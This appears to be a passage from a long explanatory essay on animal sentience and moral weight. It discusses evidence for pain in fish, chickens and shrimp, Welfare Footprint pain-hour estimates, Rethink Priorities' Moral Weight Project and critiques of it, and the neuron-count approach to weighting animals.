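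Reviews have found substantial but limited evidence of sentience in decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimp. Romero Waldhorn and Autric note that scientists have paid particularly little attention to the penaeid family, yet one penaeid species, the whiteleg shrimp, makes up about four-fifths of the shrimp killed on farms. The evidence for these shrimp is weak mostly because few experiments have been done, not because researchers looked for pain and failed to find it.

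### Does pain need a cortex, or a thought about pain?

The neuroscientist Brian Key argues that fish do not feel pain because they have nothing built like the human cortex, the layered outer part of the brain. He says that pain in humans depends on the cortex and on how its regions connect. His 2016 paper, *Why fish do not feel pain*, drew dozens of replies, most of them critical.

Critics argue that another structure might do the same job. Birds also lack the layered cortex of mammals, yet crows solve problems that many mammals cannot. Nieder and colleagues (2020) trained crows to report whether they had seen a very faint light and found neurons whose activity followed the bird's report, not just the brightness of the light. The neuroscientist Björn Merker has also described children born with almost no cortex who smile, cry and show clear preferences. Defenders of Key's view can answer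 that some cortical tissue usually survives in such children. Still, his argument shows at most that human pain uses the cortex, and pain in other animals could depend on different structures.

Other sceptics hold higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious only if the creature in some way represents itself as being in that state. A pig might then be in a pain state without being aware of it, and the pain would not feel like anything to it. Carruthers once defended such a theory and concluded that most animals have no conscious experiences, although he granted for the sake of his contractualist argument that their pain is conscious. He later came to think that there may be no fact of the matter about whether these animals are conscious.

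Higher-order theories are serious accounts of consciousness, but only their more demanding versions exclude farm animals. If consciousness requires a sophisticated thought about one's own mental states, newborn babies probably can't have it either. Surgeons who operated on babies without adequate anaesthetic, as many did until the 1980s, would then have caused them no felt pain, which few people can believe. If a simple representation is enough, a pig, and perhaps a fish, may well have one.

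Scientific opinion has moved towards accepting that many animals are conscious. In the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012), a group of neuroscientists stated that all mammals and birds, and some other animals such as octopuses, have the brain structures and processes that generate consciousness. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. For other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including crabs, shrimp and insects, it claims only "a realistic possibility" of consciousness, but says that ignoring this possibility would be irresponsible. These declarations record opinions rather than new evidence, and people who study animal minds may be more likely than other scientists to sign them. They do show that belief in chicken sentience is mainstream in science and not confined to animal advocates.

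The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who helped launch the New York declaration, develops its approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is detailed enough to guide protective measures. He argues that governments should then take precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for scientists to agree on a theory of consciousness. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate, because that is a question of values. After a review that Birch led, Britain's Parliament included decapods and octopuses in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

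Luke Muehlhauser studied the question to advise a funder, Open Philanthropy. In his 2017 report, he found arguments that consciousness requires a cortex unconvincing, but he also found no feature that clearly separates conscious animals from the rest. His rough personal probability of consciousness was well above 50% for cows and chickens, somewhat lower for trout and well below 50% for fruit flies.

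### Counting the hours

Even someone certain that hens feel pain needs to know how much of it a cage causes. The Welfare Footprint method, which the scientists Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso developed, answers in hours. It sorts pain into four intensities:

- *Annoying* pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time.
- *Hurtful* pain gets in the way of normal life, though the animal can still be distracted from it.
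- *Disabling* pain takes priority over nearly everything else and rules out enjoyment.
- *Excruciating* pain is the kind a human would feel under severe torture, unbearable even briefly.

The researchers list the harms an animal faces, such as a broken keel. They divide each harm into phases and estimate how long each phase lasts and how likely the pain is to be at each intensity. Multiplying the duration by these probabilities gives the hours of pain at each intensity for an affected animal. They then multiply those hours by the share of animals affected and add up the results for all the harms.

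Suppose, with invented numbers, that a keel fracture has an acute phase of 50 hours, with a 40% chance that the pain is disabling and a 60% chance that it is hurtful. Healing takes another 500 hours, with a 20% chance that the pain is hurtful and an 80% chance that it is annoying. The expected total for a hen with the fracture is then 20 hours of disabling pain, 130 of hurtful pain and 400 of annoying pain. If half of the flock have the fracture, the averages across all hens are 10, 65 and 200 hours.

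Schuck-Paim and Alonso applied the method in *Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens* (2021). They estimated that a hen in a cage-free aviary, compared with one in a conventional cage, avoids at least 275 hours of disabling pain (more than eleven full days), 2,313 hours of hurtful pain and 4,645 hours of annoying pain over her laying life. 80,000 Hours calls the lives of cage-free hens only "marginally better". This is compatible with the estimate, because a hen can avoid a great deal of pain and still have a bad life, especially if she breaks her keel in the aviary.

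Their later work on broilers compared conventional fast-growing birds with slower-growing ones raised under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that campaigners ask food companies to adopt. Each slower-growing bird avoided an estimated 33 hours of disabling pain, 79 hours of hurtful pain and 25 seconds of excruciating pain. These were reductions of about 66%, 24% and 78%, which imply the following approximate totals:

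| Pain over a broiler's life | Fast-growing | Slower-growing |
|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | 330 hours | 250 hours |
| Disabling | 50 hours | 17 hours |
| Excruciating | 32 seconds | 7 seconds |

The estimates for disabling pain ranged from 13 to 53 hours avoided, so it is fairly certain that this pain decreases. For hurtful pain, they ranged from 260 hours avoided to 99 hours added. Hurtful pain can increase because slower-growing birds live longer and have more time to experience it.

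Only some of the inputs to these hour estimates are measurements. Veterinary studies can show how many hens have fractures and how long a bone takes to heal, but no instrument measures how intense the pain is. Rethink Priorities found no good measure of intensity that works across species, although certain brain rhythms seem to track it in humans and some other mammals. Schuck-Paim and Alonso infer intensity from several kinds of evidence, including how much the pain disrupts behaviour and what type and dose of drug relieves it. Other experts could use the same evidence to put the acute phase of a fracture in a different category, which might move hundreds of hours from one row to another.

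The estimates also assume that the animal is sentient, and the four categories refer to human pain. If a shrimp's worst pain is much milder than ours, then calling it "disabling" because it stops the shrimp from feeding would overstate it. The method doesn't correct for this, so anyone comparing species has to make the correction themselves. It also doesn't specify how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain.

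Most of these problems matter less when choosing between cages and aviaries. Both systems house hens, so any doubt about how strongly hens feel applies equally to both. In the published estimates, the aviary also does better at all three main intensities, so we don't need to weigh the intensities against each other to know which system is worse. The problems become serious when comparing a hen's hours with a person's, or when adding up a whole life.

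### Would it be better never to have been a chicken?

Most farm animals exist only because people want to eat them or their products. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be hardly any pigs without it. The argument is that people who buy bacon benefit pigs, provided the pigs' lives are good on balance. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called this argument "the logic of the larder" and thought it was a fallacy.

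Salt objected that existence can't be a benefit, because before the pig exists there is nobody to receive it, and a pig who never exists misses nothing. Philosophers take this view seriously, but if a good life can't benefit whoever lives it, it is hard to see how a life of pure agony could harm them. Most people think it would be wrong to knowingly create such a life.

Another reply grants that the pig benefits but denies that this justifies mistreating it. Parents do not gain the right to beat a child by giving her life, even if her life is worth living overall. If anything, creating a dependent being adds to one's obligations. TABLE, which publishes on debates about food systems, makes the similar point that we may owe farm animals special care because they rely on us for food and shelter and we have bred many of them into forms that could not thrive in the wild. On this view, the larder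 defence fails even for a fairly happy pig if the farmer could easily have spared it a painful castration.

A utilitarian may not be satisfied with that, because if nobody would raise the pig on kinder terms, the alternative is no pig, and it matters whether the pig's life is worth living. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood, who has worked with livestock producers, tried to score the lives of American farm animals in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), written with Jayson Lusk. He judged the lives of beef cattle to be good and those of broilers to be slightly better than not existing, but he gave caged hens and pigs negative scores. Many animal advocates would say that he scored the broilers far too high.

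People can disagree about whether a broiler's life is worse than nothing because the answer depends on how they weigh pain against pleasure. A conventional broiler lives for around six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. It spends an estimated 50 of those hours in disabling pain and 330 in hurtful pain, which leaves about 620 if none overlap. Suppose, very generously, that the bird enjoys all 620, even while asleep, and that an hour of hurtful pain cancels just one pleasant hour. Its life is still worse than nothing if an hour of disabling pain cancels more than about six pleasant hours. Disabling pain by definition leaves no room for enjoyment, and most people would give up far more than six hours of mild contentment to avoid an hour of it. Under less generous assumptions the threshold is lower, since many of the remaining hours are sleep, annoying pain or boredom in a crowded shed.

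So the larder defence is weakest for the kinds of animals that make up most of the land animals farmed, and strongest for beef cattle on decent pasture, which are comparatively few. There is no comparable tally of good and bad hours for fish, but they are unlikely to have good lives on farms where a large share of them die before slaughter. Where animals' lives are bad on balance, the same reasoning counts against buying the products, because each extra purchase helps bring into existence an animal that would have been better off not existing.

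## How do researchers estimate an animal's moral weight?

The Welfare Footprint method measures a hen's pain in hours, but it can't compare an hour of that pain with an hour of a person's pain. Rethink Priorities tried to make that comparison in its Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led from May 2021 to February 2023. The project covered 11 kinds of farmed animal, from pigs and chickens to shrimp, bees and silkworms. Funders already measure help for people in DALYs, and Fischer's team wanted to measure help for animals on the same scale.

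### Four assumptions

Nobody can observe moral weight directly, so the team adopted four assumptions that turn it into a question about animals' minds.

Under utilitarianism, a choice between helping hens and helping people depends only on total welfare, so nobody has to work out what rights hens have or whether we owe more to our own species. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* introduces this assumption only after the estimates are finished. That seems right, since someone could accept every figure about chickens' feelings and still think that promises or family ties come first.

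Unitarianism removes moral status from the calculation by setting it to one for everybody.

Under hedonism, an animal's welfare range is the gap between its most intense pleasure and its most intense pain. People have a far greater variety of feelings than chickens do, including nostalgia and stage fright. But on this view, variety probably widens the range only if it makes the best moments better or the worst ones worse.

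Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Valence symmetry is the assumption that the best state an individual can be in is as far above neutral as the worst is below it. The welfare ranges don't depend on this assumption, but converting them into DALYs does.

Given all four assumptions, an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare, or its welfare range when we compare hours or years rather than whole lives. How much a chicken matters then depends on how intense its feelings can get, which is a question biology has some chance of answering.

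The ends of the range still need defining, because "the worst welfare an animal can have" could mean many things. The team counts only realistic biological possibilities, meaning outcomes that could happen to an animal with that body and brain. For a pig, Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests full health on a farm sanctuary at one end and a botched slaughter at the other. The team set the human maximum at the average welfare of an average person in full health, because that is the welfare lost in one DALY, though people can presumably experience pleasures well above that level.

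### From the purpose of pain to ninety traits

No instrument can compare the intensity of feelings across species. Even with humans, researchers rely on self-reports, behavior and physical reactions. So the team started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. If feelings serve a function, then animals that perform that function in more elaborate ways might feel a wider range of intensities.

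Feelings may help animals learn and let them weigh different needs on a single scale. They may also represent information that bears on survival, so that an animal registers one thing as bad and another as very bad. These three theories are compatible, and the team used all of them to choose traits that might indicate a wider or narrower range.

The list included over 90 traits. Some are mainly cognitive, such as reversal learning, the ability to switch to a new behaviour when the old one stops bringing a reward. Others concern emotion, such as parental care and anxiety-like behaviour, and a few are physiological.

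Emotional variety is on the list because bad feelings may add up. If they do, extreme pain together with extreme shame is worse than extreme pain alone, so the worst possible moment for an animal that can't feel shame is less bad. But if extreme pain takes up all of an animal's attention, shame adds nothing. The team leaned towards the second possibility but gave the first some weight.

An animal that does the job in a more complicated way doesn't necessarily feel more intensely. Richard Dawkins has suggested that the reverse might be true, since an animal that learns slowly could need stronger pain to keep it out of danger. The team included one model that allows for this.

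### Scoring a thousand pairs

With over 90 traits and 11 species, the reviewers had about a thousand questions to answer, each of the form "do carp have this trait?" The group of 11 included philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists, fish welfare researchers and a veterinarian. They aimed to spend an hour on each question and often spent two or three. If nobody had studied the trait in the species itself, they looked at its family and then at its order, and used what they found if it seemed likely to carry over. Each answer went into one of five grades:

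| Grade | Probability that the animal has the trait |
|---|---|
| Likely no | 0–25% |
| Lean no | 25–50% |
| Unknown | 50% |
| Lean yes | 50–75% |
| Likely yes | 75–100% |

These grades record whether an animal has a trait, not how much of it. Chickens and humans both care for their young, so they get the same grade for parental care. Rethink Priorities accepts that this is crude, but saw no way to score degrees of parental care without building in a bias towards humans.

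The team then checked for consistency. In the first draft, honey bees got a "lean yes" for transitive inference, the ability to work out that A beats C from seeing A beat B and B beat C, while pigs got a "lean no". The reviewers had held pigs to a stricter standard, so the team raised the pigs' rating. Someone new also rechecked 15% of the traits for each animal. The rechecks never switched a rating between yes and no, but they did change a handful of unknowns to "lean yes".

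The finished table has many unknowns, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits, and very few negative answers. This is partly because positive results are easier to publish, so scientists tend to study abilities they expect to find. The shortage of negative answers is therefore weaker evidence of rich animal minds than it looks.

### Turning traits into a number

Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how the team turned this table into welfare ranges. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs so that the spread of results reflects uncertainty about the inputs. If the reviewers graded pigs "likely yes" on a trait, for example, each run picks a probability between 75% and 100%, then uses it to decide at random whether pigs have the trait in that run. The team did this 10,000 times for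 every trait and animal.

Here the team gave traits graded "unknown" a probability of zero, although that grade stood for 50%. An animal therefore scores lower on a trait that nobody has studied than on one that researchers looked for and probably didn't find. The team chose this knowing that it would probably make the estimates for several animals too low.

In each run, an animal gets points for the traits it has. Traits the team felt sure were relevant count five times as much as the rest, and humans are assumed to get the maximum score. The animal's score divided by the human score is its welfare range, assuming it is sentient.

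In a made-up example with 10 high-confidence traits and 40 others, the human score is 10 × 5 + 40 = 90. If a hen has half the traits of each kind in a given run, she scores 45, and her range is 45/90, or 0.5.

That is the simplest of the team's eight models, which differ in the traits they include and in how they transform the scores before dividing. If a model cubes both scores, the same hen gets 0.5³, or 0.125, a quarter of the simple result. Another formula divides an animal's score on traits related to feeling by its score on cognitive traits, so a simpler mind can have a wider range than a more complex one, as Dawkins's suggestion would imply. The team gave equal weight to these eight models and a ninth, in which an animal's range is its neuron count as a share of the human count.

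Researchers then make two adjustments. One allows for the possibility that some animals fit more experience into a second than we do. The evidence is the flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady, which is higher in some animals than in humans. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for Rethink Priorities, estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, and a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks that rate. Multiplying the two gives 28%. So if a hen's frequency were 50% higher than ours, her range would rise by 28% of that 50%, or 14%, from 0.5 to 0.57. This adjustment is one reason some estimates exceed the human range.

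The other adjustment multiplies the result by the probability that the animal is sentient. The team started from estimates that three of its researchers had made in 2019 and adjusted them using a separate list of traits. An animal's probability goes up if it shows more of these traits than humans can show unconsciously, and down if it shows fewer. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two scores raised to the power of one quarter, which keeps it small. For example, an animal that starts at 40% and has twice the score of unconscious human processes goes to about 48%. Duffy concedes that the quarter is somewhat arbitrary and that a half, which would have taken the same animal to 57%, would have been as defensible.

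If the invented hen has a 90% chance of being sentient, her final figure is 0.57 × 0.9, or about 0.51. Under the cubed model it is about 0.13.

### The 2023 estimates

Rethink Priorities published the following ranges in 2023, as shares of the human range. The probabilities of sentience are medians from Duffy's document, except the one for shrimp. The team had not studied shrimp, so it used its 2019 figure for crabs.

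| Animal | Probability of sentience | 5th percentile | Median range | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.33 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.42 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.33 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.33 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.31 | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
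| Crabs | 0.31 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.22 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.04 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The intervals are very wide. For chickens, the top is more than 400 times the bottom. The low end comes almost entirely from the neuron model, which puts chickens at 0.002. That model has one-ninth of the total weighting, so its results alone fill the lowest 5%. Without it, the 5th percentile for chickens would be 0.086 and the median about 0.37.

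The median estimate of a carp's welfare range is about a quarter of a chicken's, and nearly all of that difference comes from doubt about whether carp feel anything. Duffy also gives means, and dividing an animal's mean range by its mean probability of sentience shows roughly what its range would be if we knew it was sentient. The result is 0.37 for chickens (0.326 / 0.876) and 0.39 for carp (0.175 / 0.453). The division is rough because some of the same traits went into both numbers, but it suggests that the method finds no real difference in how intensely the two animals feel.

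The probability that carp are sentient is low because the 2019 estimates did not cover carp or salmon, so the team started both from the figure for crabs. Someone persuaded by the experiments on goldfish and zebrafish would therefore have reason to use a much higher probability. At 90%, the mean for carp would be about 0.35.

Bees score higher than salmon, which Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. It kept the result because the two intervals overlap so much and because it saw no non-arbitrary way to correct the scores.

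Duffy also warns that the intervals, though wide, assume the method is sound and don't account for the chance that it is wrong.

### What the book changed

Oxford University Press published the finished work as a free book, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), which Fischer edited, with chapters by many of the project's contributors. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is the same, with better explanations and more about its limits. The models and figures did change, though, and Fischer has since said that Rethink Priorities now stands behind only what is in the book.

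Three models replaced the nine. A simple additive model, which counts traits much as in the invented example, gets 60% of the weight. A neurophysiological model, which draws on neuron counts, gets 30%. An equality model, which assigns every sentient animal the same range as a human, gets the remaining 10%.

The team had left the equality model out in 2023 because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals. One chapter of the book argues at length against the philosopher Tatjana Višak's case for equal ranges, so the 10% weight on the equality model looks like a hedge in case that chapter is wrong. With that weight, an animal that is certain to be sentient gets an average of at least 0.1, whatever the other two models give it.

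A fair comparison sets the book's means beside the 2023 means, which were sometimes far from the medians:

| Animal | Mean, 2023 (Duffy) | Mean, 2024 (Fischer) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The estimate for chickens rose by about a fifth, and the estimate for pigs fell slightly. The change for shrimp depends on which average one uses. Their mean rose by about 40%, but their median is now almost nine times what it was. The 2023 median was only 0.031 because most of the simulations gave shrimp almost no weight, while a few gave them more than a human. In the book, the medians and means are close together. A charity that had been using the old median would therefore have to revise its figures for shrimp far more than one that had been using the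 old mean.

The book's estimates for different animals are also much closer together than the 2023 estimates. A pig's welfare range was about 17 times a shrimp's by the 2023 medians, but is only 1.6 times a shrimp's by the book's means. Silkworms are no longer included because the book gives no estimates for larvae.

### Why 0.33 doesn't mean three chickens to a person

The figure of 0.33 for chickens, which people still quote more often than the newer 0.40, compares the extremes of what chickens and people can feel at a single moment. It implies something like "a chicken's worst pain is about a third as intense as a person's". Rethink Priorities rejects the conclusion that three chickens are worth one person, and Faunalytics points out that the figure doesn't mean a chicken suffers a third as much as a person in every situation.

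Comparing whole individuals means including how long they live. If a chicken's welfare range is 0.33 of a human's, a hen that could live eight years has 0.033 of the capacity for welfare of a person who lives eighty, so about 30 such hens have the same total capacity as one person. For broilers killed at six weeks, the equivalent number is around 2,000.

Those ratios are not much use either, because hardly anyone has to choose between creating a human life and creating some number of chickens. Charities choose between, for example, getting hens out of cages and preventing malaria. To compare these, they need to know how much better a year of a hen's life becomes, not her total capacity for welfare. If a campaign instead reduces the number of chickens that farmers breed, its value depends on how those chickens' lives would have gone, which a welfare range doesn't measure.

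### From a cage to a DALY

To get from a welfare range to DALYs, one also has to know how an animal is doing within its range. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with cage-free eggs, using assumed numbers. A hen's range is 10% of a human's. In a cage she is on average half as badly off as she could be, and in a cage-free system a quarter as badly off. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Let human welfare run from −50 to 50. The hen's range is a tenth as wide, so hers runs from −5 to 5.
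2. In the cage she is halfway down the negative part, at −2.5. Outside it she is a quarter of the way down, at −1.25. She gains 1.25 points.
3. Averting a DALY gives a person a year at full health instead of a year at neutral, which is worth 50 points.
4. The hen's gain is therefore 1.25/50, or 0.025 DALYs for each year she spends out of the cage.

Forty hens living outside cages for a year would then do as much good as one extra year of healthy human life. (The published version misprints an intermediate figure as 2.25%, where 10% × 25% is 2.5%, but its final answer is right.)

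The result is proportional to the welfare range. With the book's 0.40 instead of 0.1, the gain is 0.1 DALYs, and ten hens are enough. With the 5th percentile from 2023, it takes 2,000 hens, and with the 95th, fewer than five.

The 50% and 25% figures matter as much as the range, and the Moral Weight Project doesn't provide them. Someone could try to derive them from Schuck-Paim and Alonso's estimates of hours spent in pain, but would first have to decide how many hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain.

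This calculation also relies on valence symmetry. Suppose instead that human welfare runs from 0 to 100, so that people are never worse off than neutral, while a hen's runs from −9 to 1. Her range is still 10% of a human's. A quarter of the negative part is now 2.25 points, and a year of full human health is worth 100, so the gain is 2.25/100, or 0.0225 DALYs. The asymmetry therefore lowers the value of the reform by a tenth. The published version incorrectly gives 0.225 DALYs, which would be a ninefold increase.

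It falls so little because the example changes two things that nearly cancel out. The hen has more room to suffer, which raises the value of helping her, but a healthy human year also covers twice as many points, which lowers it. Changing one at a time shows that symmetry does matter:

| | Human welfare from −50 to 50 | Human welfare from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hen's welfare from −5 to 5 | 0.025 DALYs | 0.0125 DALYs |
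| Hen's welfare from −9 to 1 | 0.045 DALYs | 0.0225 DALYs |

The highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest, although the hen's welfare range is 10% of the human range in all four cases. That difference is still small compared with the uncertainty about the hen's welfare range.

### How the authors read their own numbers

Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders, though it thinks they are the best available. The website for *Weighing Animal Welfare* describes the book's results as tentative and a proof of concept. More research on the traits could change the estimates substantially. For example, if scientists found that reversal learning comes in ten levels and that shrimp reach only the second, the present method of marking it present or absent would seem to give shrimp far too much credit.

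The authors' stated beliefs are much broader than the estimates in the table. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they are 70% confident that none of the farmed vertebrates they studied has a range more than double that of any other. On the same assumptions, they are 65% confident that these vertebrates' ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range, and 60% confident that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of the vertebrates'. The 65% figure leaves about one chance in three that a person's worst pain is more than ten times as intense as that of at least one of these vertebrates, or less than a tenth as intense.

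Fischer has said that he regrets leading with the point estimates, and that the team could have explained much better that welfare ranges become moral weights only given certain philosophical assumptions. Without those assumptions, the figures are estimates of how intense an animal's best and worst feelings can get. He does stand by a qualitative conclusion: he thinks many farmed animals can probably feel pain not very much less intense than people can.

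## Are the estimated weights arbitrary?

Critics who call the weights arbitrary can have different complaints, which need separate answers. One is that the weights reflect the researchers' own judgements, so another team would have reached different numbers. Another is that counting traits doesn't measure how intensely an animal feels. A third is that there may be no fact about how a hen's pain compares with a person's, in which case no method could measure it.

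### Would another team have got other numbers?

Nick Laing runs an organisation that helps people, and he says this probably biases him towards humans. Laing (2024), in *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, picked out four points at which Rethink Priorities took an option that favoured animals. He doesn't claim that any of these choices was wrong, but he estimates how much each may have raised the results:

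| Choice | Possible effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| Using a team with no public sceptics about animals' moral weight | Unclear |
| Assuming hedonism | 1.5 to 10 times higher |
| Giving little weight to neuron counts | 1.5 to 5 times higher |
| Scoring a trait the same in an animal as in a human | 2 to 10 times higher |

Multiplying the low figures gives 4.5 and multiplying the high ones gives 500, so Laing concludes the weights could have been 5 to 500 times lower. That would reduce the 2023 median for chickens from 0.33 to between 0.07 and 0.0007.

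The top of that range is hard to defend. Laing guessed the figures for scoring traits, and he says in a footnote that giving neuron counts heavy weight would make a discount on traits largely redundant. Yet the 500 includes both in full, and using only one reduces the maximum to 100. He also left out choices that disfavored animals, and Fischer named three in reply. The team ignored senses that humans lack, such as the ability to detect magnetic fields, and gave animals no credit for traits that nobody had studied. It also gave considerable weight to measurements of the nervous system that imply differences Fischer finds implausibly large. Laing doubts that any of these choices matters by more than a factor of two, but three factors of two multiply to eight, which is more than the bottom of his range.

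His point about the team is fair. Fischer himself says he has spent much of the past 12 years on animal issues and isn't above motivated reasoning. This is a reason to check the work, but we can't infer from it how large the error is or even which way it goes. As one commenter replied to Laing, everyone who could do this research is human, and humans tend to favour their own species.

Fischer's main answer is that the choices could all favor animals and still be right. If Laing thinks a chicken's weight should be far lower, he needs a reason to believe that neuron counts track the intensity of pain, or a principled way to discount a chicken's anxiety relative to a person's.

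In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) criticizes the version of the project in Fischer's book, where the largest share of the result comes from adding up 48 traits. Shrimp and bonobos can both count as social, although a bonobo's social life is surely much richer. Scientists have studied some species so little that a low score may only reflect a lack of experiments. The score also depends on how long the list is. Suppose a hen has 24 of the 48 traits and so scores 0.5. If researchers added 4,952 narrower traits and she had a tenth of them, her score would drop to about 0.1.

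The last objection works only if the extra traits are related to feeling. Being able to follow a legal argument probably doesn't make a toothache worse, so it doesn't belong on the list, however many such abilities humans have. But the original 48 traits may not all belong there either, since anxiety and other emotions matter only if bad feelings add up. The team needs a theory of which traits matter before it can interpret the count, and the available theories are tentative.

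Fischer agreed with all of Brobin's points. He called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own, and said that some errors make the estimates too low and others make them too high. Better data on fish and flies would probably raise the estimates for those animals, while grading traits by degree would lower some estimates. He thinks two things support the results. There are general arguments that species probably don't differ much if hedonism is true, and the team chose to keep differences small unless it could justify larger ones.

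That choice seems to me to matter more than any of Laing's multipliers. Whether someone starts by assuming that a chicken's pain is about as intense as a person's or only a hundredth as intense, they will find little or nothing in the table of traits to change their mind. So the numbers are mostly the result of starting near equality and looking for reasons to move away from it.

The book also relies on judgement to divide its confidence among its three models. A commenter on Laing's critique could find only one line in the book about this division. He pointed out that people who have no idea how to weight three models still rarely give any of them less than about 3%, and that this can produce badly wrong results. Suppose 60% of a group of seven-year-olds say that gravity weakens with the square of distance, 20% say with the 20th power, and 20% say with the 200th. Averaging their answers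 gives a power of about 45, which is far from the correct answer of 2 that most of the children gave.

This judgement has a modest effect for chickens. Giving the equality model 1% instead of 10%, and sharing out the rest in the same proportions, would lower the book's estimate from 0.40 to about 0.35. The effect is larger for insects because their scores under the other models are so low.

The obvious test is for another team to estimate the weights. In *Is now the time to add to RP's great work?* (2025), Laing proposed that a new team start almost from scratch, with some members who are sceptical about animals, some from outside effective altruism and none from the original project. One commenter went further and suggested two teams, one of advocates and one of sceptics, which would publish their methods in advance, work without seeing each other's results and then try to reconcile them.

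Fischer welcomed work from other angles, including ones unfriendly to animals, but said he would prefer a single consortium because the full problem is too big for separate small teams. He said a lack of funding had held up further work. Laing answered that new researchers who collaborated with the old team from the start would find it hard to develop their own approach. I think Laing is right. Similar weights for chickens from two independent teams would be better evidence than another round of refinements by people who had already agreed on the method. As far as the published debate shows, nobody has yet funded a second team.

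### Counting neurons

The best-known rival method weights each animal in proportion to its number of neurons. It is attractive because neurons can be counted. William MacAskill suggested it as a very rough heuristic in a draft of his book *What We Owe the Future*, and concluded that farmed animals' total interests, weighted this way, are fairly small compared with those of humans.

The usual figure for a human is 86 billion neurons. A chicken has about 220 million, so Rethink Priorities puts the ratio at 390 to one. Laing says pigs have 200 times fewer neurons than humans, but this appears to be a mistake. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues counted 2.22 billion neurons in a pig's brain (*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, 2014), which makes the ratio about 39. Their 2015 *Corrigendum* left that total unchanged and put 307 million of the neurons in the cortex. *The uniqueness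 of the human brain* gives 16 billion for the human cortex, so the ratio for the cortex alone is about 52. One way to get 200 is to divide the neurons in a whole human brain by those in a pig's cortex, which another count puts at 425 million.

These counts are less certain than they look. Kazu and colleagues counted the cells in half of one pig's brain and doubled the result. The human figure comes from four men's brains, and a later study of five older women found an average of 67 billion. Goriely calculates in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the two studies are compatible with an average anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. That would put the ratio for pigs between about 27 and 45, still far below 200.

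The figure for shrimp is little more than a guess. AnimalResearch.info gives about 100,000 neurons for crabs and lobsters. If shrimp are similar, a human has 860,000 times as many. But a coconut crab uses about a million neurons just to process smells, so the shrimp figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of ten people from six to eight on a ten-point scale and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The people gain 20 points. The chickens gain 10,000, or about 26 after dividing by 390, so helping the chickens does more good. (The published version gives 12.82 for the chickens, apparently because it counts each chicken's gain as one point instead of two, and so it wrongly favours the people.) Even a method that seems harsh to chickens can favour them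 when there are enough of them.

### Why more neurons might not mean more pain

Shriver looked for arguments that would connect neurons with moral weight and found surprisingly few. One is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent. But hardly anyone thinks a cleverer person's headache is worse, as Barnett's aspirin case showed. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear, since a person at the dentist knows the pain will soon be over and a pig in pain doesn't.

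Another argument is that more neurons produce more feeling. Some studies have found that people with a thicker cortex in a certain region are more sensitive to pain, but others have found that more pain is associated with less brain volume. Researchers have also run hundreds of brain-imaging experiments in search of a reliable sign of pain. According to Rethink Priorities, pain seems to depend on the pattern of activity and what it is connected to, and nobody has found that the number of active neurons predicts how much something hurts.

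However, this evidence comes almost entirely from humans, and Shriver grants that people differ from one another far less than species do. A 10% difference between people might have no detectable effect on pain even if a 390-fold difference between species had a large one. So the human studies weaken the case for counting neurons but don't refute it.

An animal might also need a certain number of neurons before it can do the things that matter, such as represent its own body or learn flexibly. This is surely true up to a point, but bees, with under a million neurons, can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, and they seem to play. If these abilities are what matter, it makes more sense to test for them directly than to infer them from brain size.

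It is also unclear which neurons to count. Larger animals need more neurons just to move and to process touch. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, mostly in the cerebellum. That is three times as many as a human has, but hardly anyone thinks an elephant matters three times as much. Counting only cortical neurons avoids this result, but birds have no layered cortex. Using brain size instead would give birds too little weight, because *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

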